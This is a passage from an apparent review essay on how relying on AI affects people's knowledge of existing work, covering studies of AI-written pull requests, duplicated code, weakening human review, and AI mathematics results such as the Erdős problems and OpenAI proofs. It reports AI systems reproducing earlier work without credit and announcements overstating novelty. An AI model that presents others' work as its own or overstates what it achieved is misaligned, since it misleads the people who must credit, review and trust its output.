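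Suppose a reviewer knows 60% of the relevant work in a field whose literature doubles every ten years. If the reviewer stops following the field but forgets nothing, that share falls to about 42% after five years and 30% after ten. The loss would be worse for derivative work that draws mainly on recent sources and milder for work that copies old papers.

AI systems could also steer people towards older tools. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* suggests that language models may discourage the use of new or niche tools, since they help most with tools that appear often in their training data. If people also post less on public forums, others will come across fewer new tools there. Current AI systems can search the web for recent releases, which reduces the problem, but users still have to ask or read the results.

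None of the experiments described here tests whether relying on AI leaves people with outdated knowledge. Most lasted no more than a few hours, and even the colonoscopy studies tracked a skill whose target does not change. A study that did test this would have to run long enough for the field to change.

### Checking work outside one's own field

AI lets people produce work in fields they have never studied. Someone with no training in compilers who wanted to build one would once have had to spend months learning about them or find a specialist to help. Either way, someone on the project would have known a fair amount about existing compilers. Delegating to AI makes both unnecessary, so the person checking the work can be someone without that knowledge. Testing what individuals know before and after using AI would show no loss, because these people had no field awareness to lose.

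When people work with an AI agent, an employer or editor who sees only the finished work may find it harder to tell who knows the field. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with a weak background built about as good a game with the agent as those with a strong one, but understood their code less well. With the chatbot, students with a stronger background also built better games.

Newcomers may not notice the gap. In an experiment for *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novices built an enrolment application, some with unrestricted AI help. The researchers then sabotaged the code by removing an instruction to wait for a result and the steps that undo a failed enrolment. The application still appeared to work under ideal conditions. Novices who had used AI freely focused on the visible parts of the page,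 such as buttons, instead of the code that fetched the data. The paper argues that they had no sense that they had reached a point where they could not trust the AI's output.

That experiment was about errors, but newcomers who check for prior work face the same difficulty. In *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*, Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026) propose that people keep learning from AI-assisted work if they actively question the output. However, novices who intend to check may still miss inconsistencies, they add. They expect the largest differences among people with intermediate experience, who can sense that something is wrong but may not know why. Nobody has tested this proposal directly.

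### How AI could broaden what people know

AI can also introduce people to parts of a field they would never have found. *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) surveyed and interviewed developers, and an overwhelming majority of survey respondents reported using AI to learn about new technologies. Some participants said it helped them explore alternative methods without researching each one separately. One had become more willing to try new tools they understood poorly or rarely worked with. That developer now knows of more tools, but perhaps not their flaws or how they compare.

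Browsing records suggest the same thing. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that after people adopt language models, they visit a broader set of websites and increasingly combine the models with ordinary search. This seems to conflict with Melumad and Yun's finding that people did not use links to dig deeper. One possible reason is that the people in the browsing study were pursuing their own interests, while the experimental participants were working for pay. People may also adopt language models when they are about to do more research anyway. Visiting a website or receiving a link also doesn't guarantee that someone will remember what was there.

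Studies of education are more favourable to AI than most of the experiments above. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses from 2025 found generally positive effects of language models on learning. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids, with 955 students in total, and found a gain in knowledge of about half a standard deviation. It rated the certainty of this result as very low, and the effects varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find harm. These findings are compatible with the experiments above because such aids are meant to teach, whereas an agent can complete a task without the user learning anything.

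People could also use the time that AI saves them to read. In the study by Oertel and colleagues, participants took 14 and a half minutes on average to write a program with the model and almost 25 minutes without it. Screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checking when participants had used the model, and ten of them said they had checked the generated code only superficially. However, an experiment with a set task gives people little reason to read around the subject, and professionals who have to maintain the code might use the ten minutes they save differently.

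Some participants in Shen and Tamkin's study still learned while using AI, by asking how the code worked or what a concept meant. This also offers some hope, but such questions could make someone good at Trio without teaching them what they might have used instead. Asking for explanations may therefore protect understanding better than it protects field awareness.

### The missing measure

None of these studies directly measures how much people know about existing work in a field. Balepur and colleagues' recall questions come closest, but they covered code that the students had just produced. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a broader measurement problem. Controlled studies can measure whether people form new abilities, but not at the scale of current AI use. Usage data from AI tools cover that scale but do not show what users learn.

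A direct test could involve researchers in one specialty or the maintainers of a large code base. For several months, a random half would delegate searching and drafting to AI while the others did this work themselves. Everyone would take the same kind of test before and after, without tools. They could list earlier work relevant to a given problem, then mark the titles they know in a mix of 40 real and 40 invented ones. Someone who marks 30 real titles and 10 invented ones would score 75% minus 25%, or 50%. Subtracting the false claims keeps people from scoring well by marking every title. Participants could also review short proposals, some of which restate earlier work, without being told to look for copies.

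The choice of papers for the test would help to separate the routes. If the delegating group did worse on papers they had known at the start, their knowledge had faded. Lower scores on papers published during the study would mean they had failed to keep up. The test could also include older papers that were new to the participants but relevant to their tasks, to see who had come across them while working. The delegating group might also turn out to know more, which would favour AI. To study oversight outside one's field, researchers would instead compare specialists and newcomers reviewing the same AI output.

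Such a study would not need to be very large. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 35 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points, and about 140 per group would give the same chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. Keeping the comparison group away from AI for months would probably be harder than recruiting enough people. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly because participants often use ChatGPT even in studies that forbid AI.

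## Code review: duplicated code that reviewers accept

Duplicated code is easier to measure than a repeated research idea because a software team keeps most of its earlier work in one code base, where researchers can compare a new function with every existing one. Studies from 2026 show that AI coding agents often rebuild what a project already has. It is much less clear how often human reviewers notice, and nobody seems to have tested whether delegation makes them worse at noticing.

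### What a reviewer has to know

When a contributor opens a pull request, automated tests usually run, and a reviewer sees a page with the lines the change adds and removes. The reviewer comments on particular lines, then approves the change or asks for revisions. The page does not show the rest of the code base, so the reviewer has to remember it or look it up.

A second copy of an existing function can look fine in review because the original is in a file that the change does not touch. Only a reviewer who knows that the original exists, or suspects it enough to search, can object. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) gives an example from the open-source project em. An AI agent had edited swapParent.ts, and the reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file that the agent had not edited.

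People also gain this kind of knowledge by reviewing. According to Farrag's summary, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird's 2013 study of code review at Microsoft found that review spreads knowledge, keeps the team aware of changes and produces alternative solutions. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) describes authors and reviewers as learning from each other. Someone who reads a new date-handling function during review may recognise a copy of it a year later.

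### Why a second copy causes trouble

Programmers call duplicated code a clone. Copying and pasting produces clones with the same text, or the same text with different variable names. A semantic clone, or Type-4 clone, does the same job in different code:

```python
def total_price(items):
    return sum(i.price * i.qty for i in items if not i.cancelled)

def order_value(lines):
    value = 0
    for line in lines:
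        if line.cancelled:
            continue
        value += line.price * line.qty
    return value
```

Both functions add up the cost of an order and leave out cancelled items. A developer who searches the code base for "total" would find the first and miss the second.

Suppose the shop starts offering refunds, so its totals must also leave out refunded items. A developer who knows only about `total_price` updates that function. The checkout page uses it and shows the right amount, but the monthly sales report uses `order_value` and is now wrong. Both functions were correct when reviewers approved them, so no test at the time could have caught the problem. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2009 research which found that inconsistent updates to duplicated code are a major source of defects. Some duplication is deliberate, though, because two functions that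 match today may need to change separately later, and a reviewer has to know about both to judge whether that is the case.

### How often reviewers point to existing code

Farrag measured how often reviewers make comments like the one about rootedParentOf. The study covered 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 public GitHub repositories. A program looked up the names in each comment in the code base as it stood before the change. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer had named something that already existed outside the change. When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched, so coincidence explains little of the result.

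The true share is probably higher. In a sample of comments on agents' pull requests, about 82% of the references the program flagged were real, and it found only about 59% of the real ones. Correcting for both errors gives 6.5% × 0.82 / 0.59, or about 9%. Some of these comments aren't about duplication, since reviewers also name files that a contributor should update or imitate.

The comments show that some reviewers do supply knowledge of existing code, but not how many duplicates got through.

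Farrag also found that, on agents' pull requests, people with a formal connection to a project did not make such comments more often than other reviewers (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.17). This fits poorly with the idea that the comments depend on knowing the project. But GitHub's label for insiders is a crude measure of knowledge, since a project member may never have opened the relevant folder.

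### Duplication in one project, and the tone of reviews

Huang and colleagues tried to measure whether agents duplicate more code than people do. They analysed 617 pull requests from crewAI, an open-source Python project. A language model turned each function into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that functions which do similar things get similar vectors. Each pull request then received a redundancy score:

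score = max over f of [ max over g of cos(v(f), v(g)) ]

Here f is a function that the pull request adds, g is an existing function, and v(f) and v(g) are their vectors. The cosine, cos, is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. If a pull request adds two functions whose closest existing matches score 0.35 and 0.82, its redundancy score is 0.82. Huang and colleagues used the highest value because one badly duplicated function can cause trouble later. They also tried to exclude functions that contributors had only moved or renamed.

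Agents' pull requests averaged 0.2867 and human ones 0.1532, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. These scores are not percentages of duplicated code, and there is no fixed score above which two functions do the same job. The averages are also surprisingly low for the closest match in a whole code base. Many pull requests may have scored zero because they added no functions. If so, part of the gap could exist only because agents add new functions more often. A pull request that adds many functions also has more chances to score highly, and Huang and colleagues report no correction for this.

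Huang and colleagues also looked at how reviewers responded to 3,858 pull requests in popular Python repositories, including crewAI. They removed comments written by bots and used a model to sort the rest by emotion. Most comments were neutral, whether an agent or a human had written the code. Agents' pull requests drew a larger share of neutral, joyful and sad comments, while humans' pull requests drew a larger share of comments expressing anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

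Huang and colleagues infer that reviewers relax and fail to check for duplicates because agents' code looks plausible and passes its tests. That may well be right, but the tone of a comment is a poor measure of what the reviewer noticed. "Use rootedParentOf util function" would presumably count as neutral, yet it is the objection a knowledgeable reviewer should make. Reviewers may also see little point in getting angry with a machine. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most said they trusted AI-written pull requests less at first, which doesn't suggest that they relax. But they may behave differently from how they say they do.

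Huang and colleagues analysed duplication and tone separately, so they do not show that reviewers accepted the duplicates. Their comparison of agents with humans also comes from a single project, as they acknowledge. A better test would start from the pull requests with the highest redundancy scores. Researchers could confirm by hand which ones contain duplicates, then check whether any reviewer objected and whether the project merged the code anyway.

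### What agents do over a series of tasks

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed agents as they kept adding to the same code base. Its benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of five tasks each in five mature Python libraries. Each task comes with a reference solution that calls functions already in the library and, from the second task on, functions from earlier tasks in the chain. The description given to the agent explains what the new code should do without naming any of the library's functions.

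The reuse rate is the share of these existing functions that the agent's code calls. If the reference solution calls four and the agent's code calls two of them, the rate is 50%. Ma and colleagues also recorded whether the agent had opened each function's source code during the task. They counted a function as rewritten if the agent's code did not call it but called at least 80% of the functions it relies on. They applied this rule only to functions that rely on at least three others.

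They tested four models, each with two different sets of tools. Averages across the eight combinations changed as follows:

| Measure | Earliest task | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions the agent opened | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant library functions the agent reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Its own earlier functions the agent reused | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Chains containing rewritten logic so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

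Pass rates on the tests barely moved, so a team that watched only the tests would not have seen the duplicates build up.

A chain counts as duplicated from its first rewritten function onwards, so the share of duplicated chains can only rise, and its rise to 50.8% doesn't by itself show that the agents' behaviour got worse. If agents had a constant 13.8% chance of duplicating something in each task, independently of the other tasks, then 1 − 0.862⁵, or about 52%, of chains would contain a duplicate after five tasks, which is close to the observed figure. The agents did get worse at reusing their own functions, even though they almost always opened that code. They opened far less of the library but reused nearly as much of it, perhaps because they copied calls from their earlier work.

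The models differed greatly. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash left rewritten logic in 25.3% of chains with the better of its two sets of tools, while the worst combination of model and tools left it in 69.3%. None of the four models was among the strongest available by the end of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

RepoReuse had no human review the agents' code, so its results don't show what a reviewer would have caught. Human programmers also rewrite functions that already exist, but none attempted the tasks, so the results don't show whether agents do this more often than people.

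One of its experiments does suggest how a person's knowledge could matter before review begins. When Ma and colleagues gave one of the models a list of the functions it had written earlier and encouraged it to reuse them, it reused 67.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 30.0% when the instructions did not mention them. The encouragement may account for some of the difference. Still, a developer who knows about rootedParentOf can name it in the request instead of relying on the agent to find it.

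### Who does the checking

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in their sample received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. When people took part, they often steered the agent instead of evaluating the code.

This may be changing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked only at merged pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of those by agents had received no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen close to the human level of about 14%. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human ones. If delegation erodes knowledge of a code base, it would affect these developers. The paper also reports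 that agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

Reviewers also seem to become more lenient as they review more pull requests from AI agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on particular lines fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so a general rise in leniency does not explain the change.

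Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. Reviewers who were losing knowledge of the code base would also find less to say, and these data don't separate lost knowledge from lost attention. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

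### Whether developers who delegate know their code base less well

The closest professional evidence is a survey of 116 developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026). Of these, 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them which they could not explain afterwards. How well they understood the code depended on who had written it, or on whether it followed the team's shared conventions, rather than on seniority. Long experience may therefore not make up for having delegated the writing. But the survey relies on self-reports, and the 93.1% could include developers who had only one such incident in years of work.

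*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) connects this problem to the computer scientist Peter Naur's older idea that programming knowledge is a theory people build by working on a system. People who accept changes without working out how they fit into the code base may never build that theory. On this view, they would lose awareness of how the parts of a system relate as well as which parts exist.

Experiments give this some support. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, students who had been given an agent started with more accurate code when they later extended it without the agent, but they did not do much better than students who had mostly written their own. They did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code. In an experiment by Qiao and colleagues, the students who best understood the unfamiliar application switched from writing code to viewing it 4.7 times as often as the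 others. They may have learned by checking, or they may have checked more because they already understood what to look for.

Developers may not notice the loss. Oertel and colleagues asked 33 participants to rate how well they understood code they had written by hand and code they had produced with a language model. Eighteen gave both the same rating, although participants on average found more of the planted errors in their handwritten code. Afterwards, all of them agreed that in general they understand generated code less well than their own.

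None of this shows that developers who delegate for months miss more duplicates, because the experiments, like Shen and Tamkin's, lasted only a few hours. Farrag's program could be used to study this in real projects. Researchers could identify developers who began delegating most of their coding and compare how often those developers pointed to existing functions in reviews before and after the switch. They would need to compare them with similar developers who kept coding by hand, because reviewers also change as a project grows. A fall in such comments would be evidence of lost knowledge only if the reviewers still spent as long on each code change.

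### Copied code and licences

Agents can also reproduce code from outside the project, and that code's licence may set conditions on its use. The MIT licence requires anyone who passes the code on to keep the copyright notice. The GNU General Public License requires anyone who distributes a program containing the code to release the program's source on the same terms. If an agent reproduces a licensed function without its notice, the reviewer sees no sign that either condition applies.

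Copyright generally protects how code is written, not what it does. An independent rewrite of an outside function may therefore breach no licence, even though a close copy might. Within a project, however, a fully rewritten duplicate can cause as much trouble as a copied one and is harder to find.

A reviewer can recognise a close copy only by knowing the original, and other projects contain far more code than anyone can read. The contributor who recognised OxCaml's code in the OCaml pull request happened to know OxCaml. The practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample mention intellectual property as a reason for stricter review policies. But none of the review studies described here checked where generated code came from or which licence covered it, so they can't show how many breaches reviewers miss.

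### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), Martin Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology argues that teams should stop relying on human reviewers for most changes. He proposes that an independent agent review what another agent writes, and that people step in only when the reviewing agent is unsure or the change is especially risky.

Monperrus argues that agents can do everything teams want from review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge, at lower cost. A human reads the changed lines, but an agent can also read the full files, the tests and the history of every function involved. He considers it a dead end to have agents write code and humans review it. He expects reviewers to approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, because real scrutiny takes too much effort, and he expects the queue to grow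 as agents write faster. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. Monperrus thinks human reviewers will find fewer and fewer defects that agents have missed.

The claim about careless approval is plausible and fits the trend that Yu and colleagues found. But the source Monperrus cites for the claim dates from 2015, before coding agents existed.

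He also considers the objection that reviewers notice when a new abstraction duplicates an existing one. He answers that design documents and dedicated architecture reviews protect the overall design better, since pull request reviewers mostly comment on surface defects and style. That may be true of large design decisions. But a helper function like rootedParentOf is too small to appear in most design documents, and in Farrag's data, reviewers do point out such functions while reading individual changes.

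An agent could in principle catch duplicated code better than a person, because it can search the entire code base for every new function. RepoReuse gives some reason for doubt, since its agents often reimplemented functions whose code they had just opened. But those agents were writing code, and Ma and colleagues did not test an agent told to look only for duplicates, which might do much better.

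*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang et al., 2026) studied how developers respond to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. One developer recognized that the project already had what CodeRabbit was suggesting and said so in a reply. The percentages cover only the roughly 9% of CodeRabbit's comments that received a reply, and developers may fix a real problem without replying. The acceptance rate was rising when the data ended in September 2025.

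### What practitioners reply

Agarwal and colleagues analysed a random sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads by software practitioners about code review. They used language models to label passages, then used the labels to map the causes and effects that people described. The map is a record of opinion, and some of the texts may be AI-written.

Many practitioners share Monperrus's view of the bottleneck. One wrote that an engineer reviewing 200 AI-generated pull requests in a single work cycle is "skimming, not reading". Others warn that clean, professional-looking code makes reviewers less careful. But the same experience has made some reviewers more suspicious of AI-written code, so they catch more problems and take longer.

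Sources disagree about how well AI reviewers find defects. One reports that CodeRabbit caught about 82% of bugs that testers had planted, while others complain that automated reviewers comment on style and miss faults that appear only under heavy load. A tool that catches planted bugs may still miss duplicated code, because duplicated code can be free of errors.

The more serious objection is that if agents take over both writing and reviewing code, developers lose two opportunities to learn what their code base contains. Practitioners describe review as the way a team comes to understand and take responsibility for its code, and one says, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". Agarwal and colleagues describe a possible vicious circle in which shallow reviews leave people with less understanding, which makes their next reviews shallower.

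Monperrus expects agents to replace this learning with explanations on demand and up-to-date documentation. He concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations that pass on unwritten knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to preserve them. But explanations on demand help only people who know what to ask about, and a developer who has never heard of `order_value` will not ask why the code base has two ways to total an order.

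His proposal would still leave humans in charge of high-risk changes and new designs. Those reviewers would need to know the system well, but they would see few of the routine changes from which reviewers now learn it. Bainbridge described the same problem in plant operators who have to step in without recent practice.

Some practitioners recommend a compromise in which routine changes go through automated checks and people approve only the important ones. This would leave reviewers more time for changes that need human judgement, but a duplicated helper function will nearly always look routine, so the automated checks would have to catch it.

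## Mathematics and science: correct AI results that were not new or not credited

Mathematics is a good test of field awareness because a computer can separately check whether a proof is correct. Once it has verified a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, the remaining questions are mostly whether the result is new and who deserves credit.

The test is imperfect because a computer-checked proof may not capture the intended problem, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*. First Proof, an experiment in which mathematicians gave AI systems ten lemmas from their own current research, assessed attribution separately from correctness. Scientific American reported that originality was even harder to judge than correctness. The mathematician Daniel Litt told the magazine that "nothing in math is totally without precedent."

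### 700 problems that a database listed as open

Thomas Bloom's online database lists 1,179 of the questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved and marks each as open or solved. "Open" roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten of the problems listed as open.

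*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial of Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think. In one week of December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems on the list that were then marked open. Aletheia checks its own answers in ordinary language, and it returned 212 that it judged potentially correct.

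Mathematicians then reviewed the 212 answers. Most of the reviewers were not experts in the relevant areas, so they quickly narrowed the pool to 27, which a smaller group of specialists then studied. The team reached a firm verdict on 200 answers and marked the other 12 as ambiguous.

Of the 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of the correct answers relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, which often made it trivial. Aletheia had not been told which conventions Bloom's site uses, for example, and it confused different meanings of the same technical term. Only 13 answers addressed the intended question, and Feng and colleagues sorted these into four categories:

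| Category | What Aletheia did | Erdős problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found what seems to be the first correct solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Found what seems to be the first correct answer to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Found a solution, but people later discovered an earlier one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | Found that the literature already contained a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

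Only four of the 200 answers were both correct and seemingly new. The specialists thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. The best of them, on problem 1051, did lead to a more general result that mathematicians and AI systems worked out together.

The five literature identifications are a different kind of success, because Aletheia supplied knowledge that the database lacked. But its answer to problem 333 repeated the argument of a 1977 paper and named that paper only in the last line.

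### Why the literature check took longest

The team at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they searched the literature, asked outside experts and heard from readers after publication. Feng and colleagues write that none of the reductions came from mathematical errors. They found it harder to determine whether a solution already existed than to verify that it was correct.

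A reader can finish checking a proof line by line, but a search for earlier work is conclusive only if it finds the result in an older paper, since failed searches can't prove that the result is new. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty. They think it plausible that people had already found even the remaining solutions, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and never published them because they seemed unimportant.

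Erdős problem 397 shows how easy the correctness check can be by comparison. Let C(m) be the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, so that C(1) = 2, C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make a product of some of these numbers equal a product of others. Aletheia answered no, because the following equation holds for every whole number k from 3 upwards:

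C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1)

For k = 3, this becomes C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). The first two factors multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right. C(50) is 3.96 times as large as C(49), and 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544, so the two sides are equal. The general case takes a few lines of algebra.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle later found the same counterexample. The problem then turned out to be essentially identical to one that China had used in 2012 to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone on a web forum about the contest had called the 2012 problem "too easy".

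A number theorist who searched journals for work on Erdős's question would probably have missed this, since they would have little reason to look for an open research problem in a school competition. A former contestant or olympiad coach might have recognised it at once, so a reviewer from a different background could be more useful here than a second number theorist.

### "Subconscious plagiarism"

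Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI system reproduces something from its training data without crediting it. They searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it had not simply copied the solutions it rediscovered for four problems. But the logs don't show what the underlying model absorbed in training, so the search can't rule out subconscious plagiarism.

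After publication, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn noticed that Aletheia's construction for problem 935 matched one he had posted online on 20 November 2025. Aletheia clearly did not take the idea from his post, because its training data ended before that date and the logs show that it never opened the page. However, the argument is well known to experts, so both may have drawn on the same older mathematics.

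Problem 1089 looks more like unattributed reuse. The problem is to find how many points can be placed in a high-dimensional space before they must have at least a given number of different distances between them. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had solved it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had posed it. Aletheia never opened that paper, but it repeatedly mentioned the sequel, which has very similar bibliographic details, in its reasoning. Feng and colleagues call this "a very likely case" of subconscious plagiarism.

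Even when Aletheia named a source, specialists had to check it. Its solution to problem 652 relied on a theorem that it attributed to a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir. The team could not find such a theorem, but they found a similar one with different exponents in a 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians and corrected the proof accordingly.

### What a count of AI solutions means

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, set up a community wiki that tracks AI-assisted work on the Erdős problems. The wiki is useful, but a total taken from it means little unless the reader knows which kinds of results it includes. Aletheia, for example, could be credited with 13 successes or 4, depending on whether one counts solutions that already existed.

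Even a list restricted to new results needs checking. In early 2026, Feng and colleagues listed all ten problems, including two partial solutions, on which a language model had produced a novel result by itself. The literature already contained a solution to one of them, problem 281, and the AI contributed a different proof. Kevin Barreto, a co-author of the paper who was partly responsible for the AI results on another four, stresses that they closely follow earlier human arguments. Of the remaining five, the result on problem 652 follows immediately from published theorems.

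The high share of old results in the DeepMind study also depends on the choice of problems. Nine of the 13 meaningful answers, or 69%, already existed in the literature. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of the 700 "open" problems had published solutions. Aletheia would then have given meaningful answers to 9 of those 40, or about 23%, but to only 4 of the other 660, or 0.6%. Most of its meaningful answers would be old even though fewer than 6% of the problems had already been solved. This could easily happen, because a problem that someone once solved in passing is likely to be easy for AI too. The 69% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often AI repeats earlier work on harder problems.

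### The unit distance problem: a new result with missing references

The disputes since May 2026 concern much more important results. Few people doubt that the results are new, so the disputes are about who deserves credit for the ideas behind them.

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square, for example, form four such pairs. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a tiny but fixed positive number. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the result as the first AI proof that the top mathematics journal would probably have published if humans had done it alone.

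Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the AI proof and wrote individual comments. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain that Erdős's best construction used a square grid, whose points behave like numbers in a simple extension of the whole numbers. The AI proof replaces this extension with a sequence of ever larger number systems. Mathematicians had already used such sequences to build codes and pack spheres, but applying them to this problem was new. The nine also trace crucial ideas in the proof to three groups of earlier authors.

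Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, objects that the AI-written paper does not appropriately reference closely related earlier work. If a human had left out those references, she writes, mathematicians would assume that the person did not know about the work and had thought of the ideas independently. She thinks this excuse does not apply to ChatGPT, which is "in some sense 'familiar'" with all of that work. Victor Wang, another of the nine, says that the model's recorded reasoning probably shows it using work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. He asks whether those three had expected an AI to turn their papers into headline results.

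Other members of the group emphasise how original the proof is. Timothy Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". Arul Shankar takes it as evidence that AI models can have ingenious ideas of their own. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and failed, and he warns that finished proofs always look more obvious than they were. I think these views are compatible with Wood's complaint, because a proof can be highly original without crediting all the work it builds on.

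Specialists from several areas were needed to see where the ideas came from. Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Wood, who does have that background, had never heard of the problem. OpenAI's staff brought in Litt, also one of the nine, because he knew the relevant number theory. To its credit, the company sought out such people and announced the result together with expert comments. But the references were still missing when the nine read the AI's paper, even though people had already worked with an AI system to improve its exposition.

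### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to, or advances on, ten open problems, produced by an unreleased version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean version of each argument. On the day of the release, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

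Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that experts soon found recent work behind two of the most exciting results. One result improves the limit on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. The other result shows that some groups, a kind of algebraic structure, are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way. Its key step combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-authored.

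Miller saw the announcement two days after its release, when a friend showed it to him. He accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research and told Howlett that the pattern looked "completely systematic". His statement is titled *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (Miller, 2026). If a simple search would have found his paper, the people preparing the manuscript did not need rare knowledge to credit him. But the published evidence does not establish whether they failed to search or knew of his work and deliberately ignored it.

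Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, is more sympathetic to OpenAI's mathematicians. He says they did their best to attribute the ideas about soficity in the paper, and he blames the exaggeration on the company's publicity. Thom called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI has since corrected the wording of its announcement. Most readers of the original sentence would have concluded that work on the subject had stalled, and Fournier-Facio says Thom's two papers show otherwise. One could still defend the sentence by arguing that those papers supplied tools without making progress on "the main result" itself.

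Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* covers the September dispute over OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. That dispute is a separate matter because it concerns other mathematicians' unpublished research, which a reviewer could not have recognised from the literature.

### The Yang–Mills committee

In November 2026, five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the experts write that the earlier work on which the proof's construction rests is "not properly credited" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

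The committee also found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. It wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the committee's complaint about credit does not cast doubt on the result. The statement doesn't name the uncredited work, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI left out a few standard references or the source of a central idea.

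Some people criticised the committee for withholding OpenAI's material while it checked the proof and the attribution. The committee replied that a short delay lets reviewers publish a result together with an account of what it establishes. But it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed, because it thought the physics community should decide whether to have such a policy. It also plans to recruit more experts, which suggests that five leading specialists were not enough for the work ahead.

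### AI-written papers in other sciences

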